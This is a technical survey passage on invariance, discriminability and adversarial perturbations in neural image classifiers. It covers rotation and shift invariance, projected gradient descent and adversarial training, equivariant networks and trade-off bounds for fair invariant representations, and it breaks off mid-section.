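# Invariance, discriminability and adversarial perturbations in learned representations

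## What invariance and discriminability mean, and how a classifier can fail at each

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which are chains of simple numerical steps called layers. Training on labelled examples sets the layers' adjustable numbers, called parameters. The input enters as a list of numbers (a vector), in the simplest case one per pixel. Each layer turns the list it receives into another list, and the last layer gives one score per class. The class with the highest score becomes the label. The vector that a layer produces before the label is chosen is the network's representation of the input.

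Invariance means that a representation stays the same when the input changes in ways that don't affect the correct answer. A representation should also differ when a change in the input does affect the answer, which is called discriminability, or selectivity in the vision literature. Sometimes a network can easily achieve both, and sometimes it achieves one at the expense of the other. Much of the evidence on this comes from adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input computed to make a classifier err.

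### Representations, nuisances and the 6 and the 9

The meaning of "representation" is contested. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews the word's meanings in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. Under the most permissive one, any non-constant function of the data represents the data. The activity of a hidden layer then represents the input by definition, and the useful question is how well it serves a task. One standard the paper describes is the information bottleneck principle, under which the best representation is sufficient (it keeps everything in the input that bears on the task) and minimal (it keeps nothing else). Sufficiency is the ideal limit of discriminability, and minimality is the ideal limit of invariance.

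Invariance and discriminability both depend on the task. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rat in a maze, for which the texture of the walls is irrelevant while it looks for food but relevant once it looks for a place to climb out. A source of variation that does not affect the correct answer is a nuisance, so wall texture is a nuisance only in the first task. The format of the information matters too. The signals that leave the retina already contain the identity of the object in view, but only a complicated decoder could read it from them. A classifier's last step is usually a weighted sum, so it needs differences that a weighted sum can detect.

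In this literature, the oracle is the source of the true label for every input, in practice a group of human judges. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) uses the oracle to classify changes to an input. A change is a nuisance perturbation if the oracle gives the same label before and after, and a semantic perturbation if the label differs. These definitions apply to a single change at a single input, not to whole families of changes such as rotation.

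Lopez-Paz (2016), in *From Dependence to Causation*, points out that people write the same digit at slightly different angles, so a digit classifier benefits from a representation that doesn't change under slight rotations. Taken to the extreme, the same invariance makes sixes and nines indistinguishable. If $\phi(x)$ is the representation of an image $x$ and $R$ is a half turn, full invariance to rotation requires $\phi(Rx) = \phi(x)$ for every image. A half turn changes a 6 into a 9, so $\phi(6) = \phi(9)$. Every later layer receives the same vector for both digits and must give both the same label, so the classifier gets at most half of them right on a test set with equally many sixes and nines. Training the later layers further cannot help, because their input no longer distinguishes the two digits. For a 6, then, a turn of ten degrees is a nuisance perturbation and a turn of 180 degrees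 is a semantic one. For an 8, the half turn is also a nuisance perturbation, because the result is still an 8.

A pre-image is the set of all inputs that produce the same output at a given layer. In the example, the pre-image of the 6 contains the 9. Ordinary networks also have large pre-images, because many of their steps discard information. One common step replaces every negative number with zero, so two inputs to that step that differ only in their negative numbers give the same output. Inputs that match at one layer also match at every later layer, and so in their final scores and label, which means that pre-images never shrink from one layer to the next.

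A complication arises when a nuisance goes together with the thing of interest. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, take the ripeness of an apple as the target $s$ and its colour as the other feature $n$. If ripe apples tend to be red, any response $r$ that tracks ripeness will correlate with colour too, and nobody should count this against it. They therefore measure invariance with ripeness held fixed:

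$$\text{invariance} = 1 - \frac{I(n; r \mid s)}{H(r \mid s)}$$

Here $H(r \mid s)$ is the variability that remains in the response once ripeness is known, and $I(n; r \mid s)$ is the part of it that colour explains. A value of 1 means that colour makes no difference to the response among apples of equal ripeness. Their counterpart to discriminability is $I(s; r)/H(s)$, the share of the variability in ripeness that the response captures. They call this sensitivity and consider it desirable, but in work on adversarial examples the word usually means an unwanted reaction to changes that do not matter.

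### From visual cortex to adversarial examples

DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, describe the task of the visual system as treating all the retinal patterns that one object can cause as equivalent, while confusing none of them with images of other objects. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel proposed that two types of cell in the primary visual cortex do different parts of this work. Simple cells combine their inputs roughly like a logical AND, which makes them selective for an edge at one orientation, and complex cells combine simple cells of the same orientation roughly like an OR, which makes them tolerant. Researchers still disagree about whether selectivity and tolerance compete. According to DiCarlo and colleagues, the neurons most selective for shape in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing,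 are the least tolerant of changes in position, contrast and clutter. Yet Rust and DiCarlo (2010), in *Selectivity and Tolerance (‘Invariance’) Both Increase as Visual Information Propagates*, found that both properties increase in the population as a whole between area V4 and IT. *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions* rejects the trade-off even for single cells: if tolerance means that a neuron keeps its preferences among shapes when size, position or orientation changes, the more selective neurons are also the more tolerant ones. The problem became pressing for artificial networks when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that changes too small for people to notice could make a good image classifier give a wrong label. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

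### Small perturbations, norms and margins

Tiny changes to an image do not normally alter what it shows, so it had seemed safe to assume that a network that classifies an image correctly would also classify very similar images correctly. Szegedy and colleagues tested this assumption by taking an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, then searching for the smallest change $r$ that made the network assign $x + r$ to class $l$ while keeping all pixel values in the valid range of 0 to 1. The smallest change is hard to compute exactly, so they used an approximate search. For every network and sample they studied, it found a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original by eye. Other networks, including some whose training data did not overlap with the first network's, also misclassified many of these images.

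*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) said the results suggest that classifiers with excellent test scores still do not learn the concepts that determine the correct label. This goes a little beyond the evidence. The experiments show that the network labels some images very close to ordinary ones differently from how people would, but not what the network relies on instead. The effect has lasted. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still begins with a picture of a panda that a network labels correctly and a second picture, identical to the human eye, that it labels as something else.

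Calling a perturbation small requires a measure of its size, and two are common. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, or straight-line distance. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The ε-ball around an input is the set of all inputs within distance ε of it under the chosen norm.

The choice of norm matters because two changes to an image can have nearly the same L2 size but very different L-infinity sizes, and neither norm measures how different the image looks to a person. An image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. An L-infinity ball with ε = 0.1 lets every pixel shift by a tenth of the full range, and if all of them do, the L2 size of the change is 0.1 × 28 = 2.8. Flipping eight pixels from black to white has an L2 size of about 2.83 but an L-infinity size of 1. The first change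 looks like a faint haze over the whole image, while the second could close a gap in a pen stroke.

The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. Every adversarial example gives an upper bound on the margin, because the nearest differently labeled point can be no farther away. A lower bound requires a proof that no point within some radius changes the label, and models that come with such a proof are called certified. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that stay correctly classified under the strongest attack found within the ε-ball. It has no meaning without a stated norm and ε, and it tends to overstate the model's robustness, because a better attack might have succeeded where the one used failed.

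### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The attack that became standard is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, placed at the centre of both attack and defence. It works with the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the parameters and leaves the images alone. The attack leaves the parameters alone and raises the loss by adjusting the image:

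1. Start at a random point in the ε-ball around the image.
2. Compute, for every pixel, whether a slightly higher or a slightly lower value would raise the loss, and move each pixel a small step in that direction.
3. If the result has left the ball, return it to the ball. Under the L-infinity norm this means resetting any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value to the limit.
4. Repeat until the loss stops rising.

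An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε. The repeated version is stronger, but it climbs to a local peak of the loss, and there could be a higher one elsewhere in the ball. Mądry and colleagues examined this by restarting the climb from 100,000 random points around each of a few images. The peaks were far apart but nearly equal in height, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist, so withstanding the attack is good evidence that a network is robust, but not proof.

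Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. In the formula of Mądry and colleagues, $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss, $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of labelled images $(x, y)$, and $S$ for the set of allowed perturbations, usually an ε-ball:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

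The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation with the highest loss for each image. The outer minimisation is training, which chooses the parameters that minimise the average of this worst-case loss. In practice, one replaces each training image with the worst version that projected gradient descent finds, then takes an ordinary training step on it.

The label $y$ in the formula is fixed while $\delta$ ranges over all of $S$. Adversarial training therefore enforces an invariance, a constant label throughout the ball, which is correct only if the oracle's label is also constant there. If the ball around a 3 includes an image that people would read as a 5, minimising the loss means training the classifier to label that image a 3. Mądry and colleagues meant $S$ to capture perceptual similarity, and they named better notions of similarity as a direction for later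 research.

### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose a network classifies an input correctly and somebody then changes the input. The true label and the prediction may each change or stay the same, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Prediction stays the same | Prediction changes |
|---|---|---|
| **True label stays the same** | Correct: the network ignores a nuisance | Error: sensitivity-based adversarial example |
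| **True label changes** | Error: invariance-based adversarial example | Correct, if the new prediction matches the new true label |

Sensitivity-based adversarial examples expose failures of invariance, and invariance-based examples expose failures of discriminability. Jacobsen and colleagues introduced invariance-based examples without limiting the size of the change, and in their experiments they altered what an image shows while the network's output stayed fixed. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) confine both kinds to an ε-ball. They also point out that the usual test for a sensitivity-based example checks that the prediction has changed and that the perturbation is smaller than ε, but assumes, usually without stating it, that the true label has not changed. If this assumption holds everywhere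 in the ball, invariance-based examples exist only outside it. Otherwise, they can also lie inside it, and Tramèr and colleagues produced some there by changing the true label of digits within a model's certified range.

The two names do not always pick out different inputs. Take an image $x^*$ that people read as a 3 and a network labels 5, and compare it with two other images, both of which the network classifies correctly. Relative to $x_1$, a clean 3, the true label has stayed the same and the prediction has gone from 3 to 5, which makes $x^*$ a sensitivity-based example. Relative to $x_2$, a clean 5, the prediction has stayed at 5 and the true label has gone from 5 to 3, which makes it an invariance-based example. In the notation of Jacobsen and colleagues, with $D$ for the classifier and $o$ for the oracle, the two comparisons are

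$$\text{with } x_1: \quad o(x_1) = o(x^*) = 3, \quad \text{but } D(x_1) = 3 \text{ and } D(x^*) = 5$$

$$\text{with } x_2: \quad D(x_2) = D(x^*) = 5, \quad \text{but } o(x_2) = 5 \text{ and } o(x^*) = 3$$

Both names describe the same wrong answer and differ only in which clean image $x^*$ is compared with. Tramèr and colleagues object that without a limit on the size of the change, the invariance-based attack becomes trivial, because any ordinary 8 that a network mistakes for a 3 would count as an attack on every 3 in the dataset. With a size limit, the two names can describe different failures. When $x^*$ lies close to the clean 3 and far from the clean 5, the network's margin around the 3 is too small. When it lies close to the clean 5, the network has missed a true boundary between classes that a small change can cross.

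The same search procedure can look for either fault. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses such a procedure on 77 output units of an image network. It produces invariant images, in which large changes preserve a unit's response, and adversarial images, in which small changes disrupt it.

Some inputs fit in neither row of the table because they no longer have a true label. Tramèr and colleagues assign them to a "garbage class" and exclude them from their definition of invariance-based examples. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) studies this excluded case by reversing the usual constraint, so that the perturbation must be larger than a set size and the prediction must stay correct. Small colour photographs are altered until they look like noise, yet the network keeps the original label with almost full confidence. A second network, trained separately, still assigns the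 original label to about half of the most heavily altered images. Borji's direct evidence about people is a pilot with five participants, which supports the existence of a gap between human and machine but is too small to measure it well.

Experiments are needed to settle whether a network that ignores more must also distinguish less, and which of the two faults adversarial perturbations exploit. A network that ignores a semantic change must distinguish less, as the 6 and the 9 show, but one that ignored only nuisance perturbations would keep every distinction the task needs. Whether training can produce such a network depends on how well the nuisances can be specified beforehand and whether they vary independently of the label in the data. As for adversarial perturbations, attacks within a small ball around an input are designed to find excess sensitivity. The usual defence adds invariance,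 which may make the network vulnerable to attacks that exploit excess invariance instead. Shifts and rotations of an image are the best place to start, because we can specify in advance exactly which changes the network should ignore.

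## Ignoring a known transformation: shifts and rotations

A network should ignore every shift of an image if the object's position does not matter, and every rotation if its orientation does not matter. Sets of changes like these have a mathematical structure that we can use to prove what an invariant representation can keep and calculate how much the invariance reduces the margin.

### Groups and orbits

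A group is a set of transformations in which applying any two in succession gives a transformation that is also in the set. The set must include the transformation that changes nothing, and each member must have an inverse that undoes it. The four rotations of an image by multiples of 90 degrees form a group. So do the circular shifts, in which pixels pushed off one edge come back in at the opposite edge. Rotations of at most ten degrees do not, because two in a row can add up to twenty. Because rotations add up in this way, a representation that is exactly invariant to every ten-degree turn is also invariant to eighteen of them in a row, which make a half turn, so it cannot distinguish a 6 from a 9.

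The orbit of an image is the set of images that the group can turn it into. Every image belongs to exactly one orbit, and an invariant representation gives all images in an orbit the same vector.

Invariance alone is easy to achieve, since a representation that gives every image the same vector has it. Anselmi, Rosasco and Poggio (2015), in *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning*, therefore add a second condition. Write $I \sim I'$ when two images share an orbit, and $\mu$ for the representation:

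$$\text{invariance:}\quad I \sim I' \Rightarrow \mu(I) = \mu(I')$$

$$\text{selectivity:}\quad \mu(I) = \mu(I') \Rightarrow I \sim I'$$

If both hold, two images have the same representation exactly when one is a transformation of the other. Most tasks need less selectivity than this. A digit classifier, for example, has no reason to distinguish two people's handwritten 3s. But if such a representation exists, it is possible to ignore the group without losing any other distinction.

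### Pooling over the orbit

It does exist, and Anselmi and colleagues build it from templates, which are fixed reference patterns of the same size as the image. For each template $t$:

1. Make every transformed copy $gt$ of the template, where $g$ runs through the group $G$.
2. Compute the inner product $\langle I, gt \rangle$ of the image with each copy, by multiplying the two pixel by pixel and adding up the results.
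3. For every threshold $b$, record the share of these inner products that are at most $b$.

For a finite group, the recorded number is

$$\mu^t_b(I) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \mathbf{1}\big[\langle I, gt\rangle \le b\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Transforming the image only reorders the list of inner products, so the shares stay the same, which proves invariance. For selectivity, Anselmi and colleagues treat each orbit as a cloud of points and each template as a direction in which the cloud casts a shadow. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, two clouds whose shadows agree in every direction are the same cloud. Two images with equal shares for all templates and thresholds must then have the same orbit. The proof covers compact groups in which the order of two transformations makes no difference, such as circular shifts or rotations of a flat image.

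The thresholds are essential. If step 3 kept only the average of the inner products, every template would provide information only about the image's total brightness. This is because, under circular shifts, the average equals the sum of the image's pixels times the sum of the template's pixels, divided by the number of pixels. For example, the rows (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) are not shifts of each other. With (1, 1, 0, 0) as the template, the first row gives the inner products 2, 1, 0 and 1, and the second gives 1 four times. Both average 1, but the share of inner products that are at most 0 is a quarter for the first row and zero for the second.

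The scattering transform, described in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (Bruna and Mallat, 2012), deals with the same loss by adding layers. It compares the image with wavelets, which are short wave patterns at several scales and orientations, takes the magnitude of each response and averages the magnitudes over positions. Without the magnitudes, the average would be zero for every image, because the positive and negative parts of a wavelet cancel. Averaging discards how the magnitudes vary from place to place, so a second layer applies wavelets to the first layer's magnitudes and averages again. Bruna and Mallat show two very different images with the same first-layer averages but different second-layer ones.

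Bruna and Mallat also explain that a digit classifier should not be exactly invariant to all deformations, because bending and stretching can turn a 1 into a 7. They instead require that a small deformation change the representation only slightly. This stability does not by itself protect against adversarial perturbations. *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2023) put a scattering transform in front of a small network for CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. This made the network somewhat more robust, but adding random noise seemed essential to the gain.

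### What invariance costs: one pixel

Selectivity guarantees that different orbits get different representations, but it does not guarantee the wide gap between classes that robustness requires. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) study this in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* with two classes of one image each: a white dot on a grey background, and a black dot in the same place. Grey is 0, white is +1 and black is −1, and each image has $d = 784$ pixels. The table gives the L2 margin of three classifiers at the white-dot image. The black-dot image has the same margins, with the changes reversed.

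| Classifier | L2 margin | Smallest change that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Best without restrictions | 1 | Fade the dot to grey |
| Best shift-invariant | √2/2 ≈ 0.71 | Fade the dot by half and add a half-strength black dot elsewhere |
| Best linear shift-invariant | 1/√784 ≈ 0.036 | Darken every pixel by 1/784 |

The two images differ by 2 in one pixel, so a boundary halfway between them is at distance 1 from each. An attacker who crosses it has erased the dot, which few people would call a small change.

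A shift-invariant classifier must give the white dot one label in all 784 positions and the black dot another label in all 784. The closest images from the two orbits have their dots in different places, so they differ by 1 in two pixels and are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. The label must change somewhere on the line between them, so no shift-invariant classifier can have a margin above half that distance for both classes. A classifier that assigns each image to the nearer orbit reaches this limit.

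The last row also requires the classifier to be linear, meaning that it compares a weighted sum of the pixels with a threshold. Singla and colleagues prove that if such a classifier must treat all shifts alike, the best it can do is weight every pixel equally. The white-dot image then scores +1 and the black-dot image −1. Subtracting 1/784 from every pixel lowers the first score to 0, although the dot is still there and the change is too small to see. The L2 size of this change is $\sqrt{784 \times (1/784)^2} = 1/28$.

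Invariance lowers the margin from 1 to 0.71, and crude averaging lowers it further to 0.036. Only the second loss gets worse as images get larger, because 0.71 does not depend on $d$ while $1/\sqrt{d}$ shrinks towards zero. A small change to the rule avoids most of this second loss. The classifier can move every pixel value 0.3 closer to zero, stopping at zero, before adding the values up. It remains shift-invariant, but a faint darkening of the whole image no longer accumulates, and the margin rises to 0.7.

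The representation of Anselmi and colleagues also distinguishes the two dots, though the difference may be small. If the template is a single pixel, the recorded shares for the two images differ by at most 1/784. They prove that enough random templates will approximate the distances between a finite set of orbits in their full representation. They leave open how to build a representation that preserves the original distances.

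### Shift invariance in trained networks

Singla and colleagues' theorem applies to any two sets of images that a linear shift-invariant classifier can separate. For any linear classifier, the average score over all shifts of an image depends on the image only through its pixel sum. Unequal weights therefore spread out the scores of an image's shifts without moving the classes' average scores further apart.

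Singla and colleagues show that some neural networks, although nonlinear, learn linear boundaries in this example. Their proof concerns two-layer networks of infinite width, whose training has an exact mathematical description. A fully connected network, in which each pixel has its own weights, learns a boundary with a margin that does not depend on the image size. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position. If it then averages the responses over the whole image, it learns a boundary that depends only on the pixel sum. Networks of ordinary width behaved the same way when Singla and colleagues trained them on the two dots. An attack needed an L2 change of about 1 for the fully connected network and about $1/\sqrt{d}$ for the convolutional one. Invariance alone does not require such a small margin, because a small convolutional network with suitable thresholds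 can compute the rule whose margin is 0.7.

In their best-controlled experiment on real data, they trained convolutional networks of a single design on MNIST, varying only how far the image wrapped around at its edges. The network with no wrapping gave an image the same label after a random shift 18% of the time, compared with 98% for the network with full wrapping. The more shift-invariant networks were less robust to projected gradient descent attacks.

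Comparisons between architectures also link greater shift invariance to lower adversarial robustness, but this evidence is weaker because the architectures differ in many other ways. On CIFAR-10, the early convolutional network AlexNet kept the same label under shifts 35% of the time and a sparse fully connected network did so 29% of the time, compared with more than 75% for a range of residual networks, a later convolutional design. AlexNet and the fully connected network were less accurate on clean images but lost accuracy more slowly as the attack grew stronger. On ImageNet, two vision transformers that kept their labels 78% and 84% of the time were much more robust than two residual networks that did so 87% and 88% of the time. Such a small difference in shift invariance is unlikely to fully explain the difference in robustness.

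Singla and colleagues also found a case in which the shift-invariant network was more robust. They used artificial signals of 2,000 numbers each and measured the average L2 size of the perturbation that an attack needed. When each class consisted of 50 orthogonal random vectors, the average was 0.113 for the fully connected network and 0.033 for the shift-invariant convolutional network. When one class consisted of sine and cosine waves with odd frequencies and the other of those with even frequencies, the averages were 0.129 and 0.272, respectively. The effect of shift invariance depends on where the shifted copies of the signals lie. Shifts of a random vector point in new directions and together span all 2,000 dimensions, so the invariant network must fit a much larger set of signals into each class. Shifts of a wave combine the sine and cosine of the same frequency, which the class already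 contains.

### Training for rotations and training against attacks

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) study rotations in *Can we have it all?* and produce the invariance through training, by adding randomly rotated copies of the images to the training set. They widen the range of rotations step by step from 0 to ±180 degrees. In their MNIST experiments, reported in the supplement, the margin shrank as the range grew. The average L2 distance from a test image to the decision boundary, as estimated by an attack, fell from about 5 to below 4. Accuracy under projected gradient descent with an L-infinity ε of 0.3 fell from about 65% to 20%, even though the test images were upright.

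Kamath and colleagues also found the reverse. As they trained networks against larger perturbations, the networks' predicted labels changed more often when images were rotated or shifted. The table shows the results of their attempts to get both properties in one convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The attack is projected gradient descent with ε = 8/255, and the images are rotated by random angles of up to 180 degrees in either direction.

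| Training | Upright images | Rotated images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, upright images | 92.9% | 34.0% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary, all rotations | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, upright images | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| Adversarial, all rotations | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
| Adversarial first, then all rotations | 85.5% | 84.0% | 0.0% |
| All rotations first, then adversarial | 81.0% | 33.2% | 45.8% |
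| All rotations first, then the curriculum | 66.6% | 63.0% | 37.2% |

Training for one property after the other does not work, because the second stage erases what the first achieved. The curriculum in the last row makes both tasks harder together. Each time the learning rate drops, the curriculum widens the range of rotations and enlarges the allowed perturbation. This beats plain adversarial training on rotated images in all three columns. Its accuracy is still more than 20 percentage points lower on rotated images than that of ordinary rotation training, and about 8 points lower on attacked images than that of adversarial training on upright images.

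Kamath and colleagues also prove a trade-off in a simple statistical model. Each input contains one reliable number, which matches the label with probability $p$ and stays in place under rotation. The many other numbers are only weakly related to the label, and rotation moves them around. A small perturbation can reverse all the weak clues at once, which leads to the bound

$$\text{accuracy under attack} \;\le\; 1 - \frac{1-p}{p} \times \text{accuracy on rotated inputs}$$

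With $p = 0.6$, a classifier that is right on 97% of rotated inputs can be right on at most 35% of attacked ones. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness cannot both be high, but this conflict concerns accuracy, not invariance. A classifier that uses only the reliable number gives the same label under every rotation and every small perturbation, and it is right with probability $p$ on ordinary, rotated and attacked inputs. The trade-off arises when a classifier uses the weak clues to exceed that accuracy.

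Some of the margin lost in these experiments may be due to the task being harder, since training on all rotations lowered accuracy on upright, unattacked images from 93% to 85%. Much of this difficulty is unnecessary for ordinary photographs. *Training or Architecture?* (2021) points out that natural images have a usual orientation, so a classifier for them does not need invariance to all rotations. Exact rotation invariance is desirable for photographs of skin lesions, which have no right way up. Singla and colleagues similarly suggest removing invariances that a task does not need to improve robustness.

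### Building the transformation into the architecture

An equivariant representation keeps track of a transformation instead of discarding it. If $g$ acts on the image, the representation changes in a matching, predictable way:

$$f(g \cdot x) = \rho(g)\, f(x)$$

Here $\rho(g)$ is the operation on the representation that corresponds to $g$. Invariance is the special case in which $\rho(g)$ does nothing. A network can stay equivariant through most of its layers and pool over the orbit only at the end. This keeps the orientation available until the pooling step.

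*Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) reported that rotation-equivariant networks withstood attacks based on small shifts and rotations significantly better than standard networks, and attacks based on local distortions slightly better. However, these attacks mostly use changes that the architecture is designed to handle. Kamath and colleagues found that equivariant networks, like standard ones, became less robust to ordinary pixel perturbations as the range of rotations in training grew.

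A more recent paper, *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025), reports the opposite effect of equivariance. Wang and colleagues trained a ten-layer network on CIFAR-10, without adversarial training, in which every convolutional layer is equivariant to quarter turns. The network classified 52.4% of images correctly under projected gradient descent with ε = 0.03, close to the 54.0% of a standard network with adversarial training. Kamath and colleagues found that a standard network without adversarial training scored about zero at nearly the same ε. Wang and colleagues varied the architecture, while Kamath and colleagues varied the rotations in the training data, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. Still, if the result of Wang and colleagues is right, building in a symmetry provides most of the benefit of adversarial training at this ε.

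Wang and colleagues' results call for caution because they attacked their networks only with the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, which both follow the gradient of the loss. A network with uninformative gradients can defeat these attacks and still be vulnerable to others. *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* checked for this with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes one that uses no gradients. The benefit of equivariance also varied greatly between Wang and colleagues' designs. Networks with a rotation-equivariant layer followed by ordinary layers classified almost no images correctly under projected gradient descent at larger ε. On attacked images that already had noise, blur or similar damage, the best partly equivariant design, which combined rotation and scale, averaged 3.0% accuracy at ε = 0.01, against 7.3% for the standard network.

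The theory in the paper does not explain a large gain either. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the gradient of the class scores has the same size at every point of an orbit. A network that meets these conditions is about equally easy to attack whether an image is upright or on its side, but it could be fragile in both positions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that equivariance does not constrain how the gradient varies for perturbations that leave the orbit. The orbit of an image under quarter turns has at most four members, usually far apart, so nearly every small pixel perturbation leaves it.

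## Removing a nuisance that is correlated with the label

Anselmi and colleagues' representation is invariant to a group of transformations and keeps every distinction between orbits. That guarantee applies to single images and does not cover how often each label occurs with each transformation. Suppose that in a set of scanned digits the 8s are usually tilted and the 3s usually upright. A representation that is invariant to tilt still distinguishes 8s from 3s, so anyone who sees it can guess the tilt better than chance.

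Some applications, such as those studied in fairness research, need a representation from which nobody can infer the nuisance, which may be an applicant's gender. Invariance then means statistical independence, so the representation must have the same distribution for every value of the nuisance. If the nuisance is correlated with the label, a representation can only meet this standard by losing some information about the label.

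### Two coins that agree 80% of the time

Let the label $Y$ and the nuisance $A$ be fair coins, each 0 or 1, that agree 80% of the time. The input reveals both, so a classifier with full information is always right. Now require the representation $Z$ to be independent of $A$. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a bound on the errors that must follow. For the coins, the argument has four steps:

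1. The classifier computes its prediction from $Z$, so the prediction is also independent of $A$. It must therefore predict 1 for the same share $q$ of inputs in the group with $A = 1$ and the group with $A = 0$.
2. In the group with $A = 1$, 80% of the labels are 1. A classifier that predicts 1 for a share $q$ of this group is wrong on at least $|0.8 - q|$ of it.
3. In the group with $A = 0$, 20% of the labels are 1, so the error rate is at least $|q - 0.2|$.
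4. The distances from $q$ to 0.8 and to 0.2 add up to at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, whatever $q$ is.

The two groups are equally large, so the overall error rate is at least 0.3 and accuracy is at most 70%. The general bound is

$$\text{Err}_{A=0} + \text{Err}_{A=1} \;\ge\; \big|P(Y=1 \mid A=0) - P(Y=1 \mid A=1)\big|$$

An encoder that sees both coins can reach 70% by giving each input one of three marks:

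| | Mark "1" | Mark "0" | Mark "unclear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100 inputs with A = 1** | 20, all with Y = 1 | 20, all with Y = 0 | 60, all with Y = 1 |
| **100 inputs with A = 0** | 20, all with Y = 1 | 20, all with Y = 0 | 60, all with Y = 0 |

Each mark is equally common in both groups, so it gives no information about $A$. The classifier is right on the 40% of inputs with a clear mark and on half of the rest, which is 70% overall. This is lower than the 80% it would get by ignoring $Y$ and copying $A$.

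Zhao and Gordon also show that under partial independence, where the classifier may predict 1 more often in one group than in the other, the bound falls by the difference between the two rates. In the coin example, a difference of 0.2 lowers the bound from 0.6 to 0.4 and raises the accuracy limit to 80%.

When the groups differ in size, overall accuracy can hide a high error rate in the smaller one. Suppose 90% of inputs had $A = 1$, with the same share of labels equal to 1 in each group as before. With some encoders, all the errors would then fall in the small group, giving it an error rate of 60% while the overall rate was only 6%. As *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) states the result, at least one group must have an error rate of at least half the gap.

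### Accuracy against leakage

*Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2022) places every representation on a plane. The horizontal axis is $I(Y;Z)$, the number of bits $Z$ provides about the label, and the vertical axis is $I(A;Z)$, the number of bits it provides about the nuisance. A fair coin holds one bit, so for the two coins every representation lies in a square with sides of length 1.

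A constant representation sits at the bottom left because it contains no information about either coin. The full input sits at the top right. The ideal representation would sit at the bottom right, with all the information about $Y$ and none about $A$, but no representation can reach this corner if the coins are correlated, because $Y$ itself contains information about $A$. For the same reason, no representation can reach the top left corner, with all the information about $A$ and none about $Y$.

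Zhao and colleagues calculate how close to the ideal corner a representation can get along each of the two edges that meet there. They assume that the input determines both $Y$ and $A$. Write $H$ for the number of bits a variable holds and $\Delta$ for the gap on the right-hand side of Zhao and Gordon's bound:

$$\text{with no leakage:}\quad \max I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - \Delta \cdot H(A)$$

$$\text{with no loss about } Y\text{:}\quad \min I(A;Z) = I(A;Y)$$

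For the coins, the first limit is 1 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4 bits. The three marks reach this limit because they determine the label for 40% of inputs and give no information about it for the other 60%. The second limit is about 0.28 bits, which is the mutual information between $Y$ and $A$.

An encoder can also choose at random between two representations, which gives any point on the straight line between them. The line from (0.4, 0) to (1, 0.28) is therefore attainable, so a representation above it is not optimal. The frontier of the best possible representations might lie below the line, since for classification the paper does not locate the frontier between its two ends.

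For regression, where $Y$ and $A$ are continuous numbers, it does. Accuracy is now the share of $Y$'s variance that $Z$ explains, and leakage is the share of $A$'s variance that it explains. If $\rho$ is the correlation between $Y$ and $A$, and $Z$ may explain a share $\alpha$ of $A$'s variance, with $\alpha$ no larger than $\rho^2$, the bound on the share of $Y$'s variance can be written as

$$\Big(|\rho|\sqrt{\alpha} + \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)(1-\alpha)}\Big)^2$$

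With $\rho = 0.6$, which is also the correlation between the coins, a representation with no leakage explains at most 64% of the variance in $Y$. Allowing 1% leakage raises this limit to 73%, and allowing 10% raises it to 90%. Explaining all the variance requires 36% leakage. The limit therefore falls by far the fastest as the last traces of the nuisance are removed. Zhao and colleagues prove that representations can reach this curve when the underlying features are normally distributed.

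### How close existing methods come

These formulas do not supply an encoder for real data. Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2021), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, compute one by choosing the encoder that maximises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\text{Dep}(Z, Y) - \lambda\,\text{Dep}(Z, A)$$

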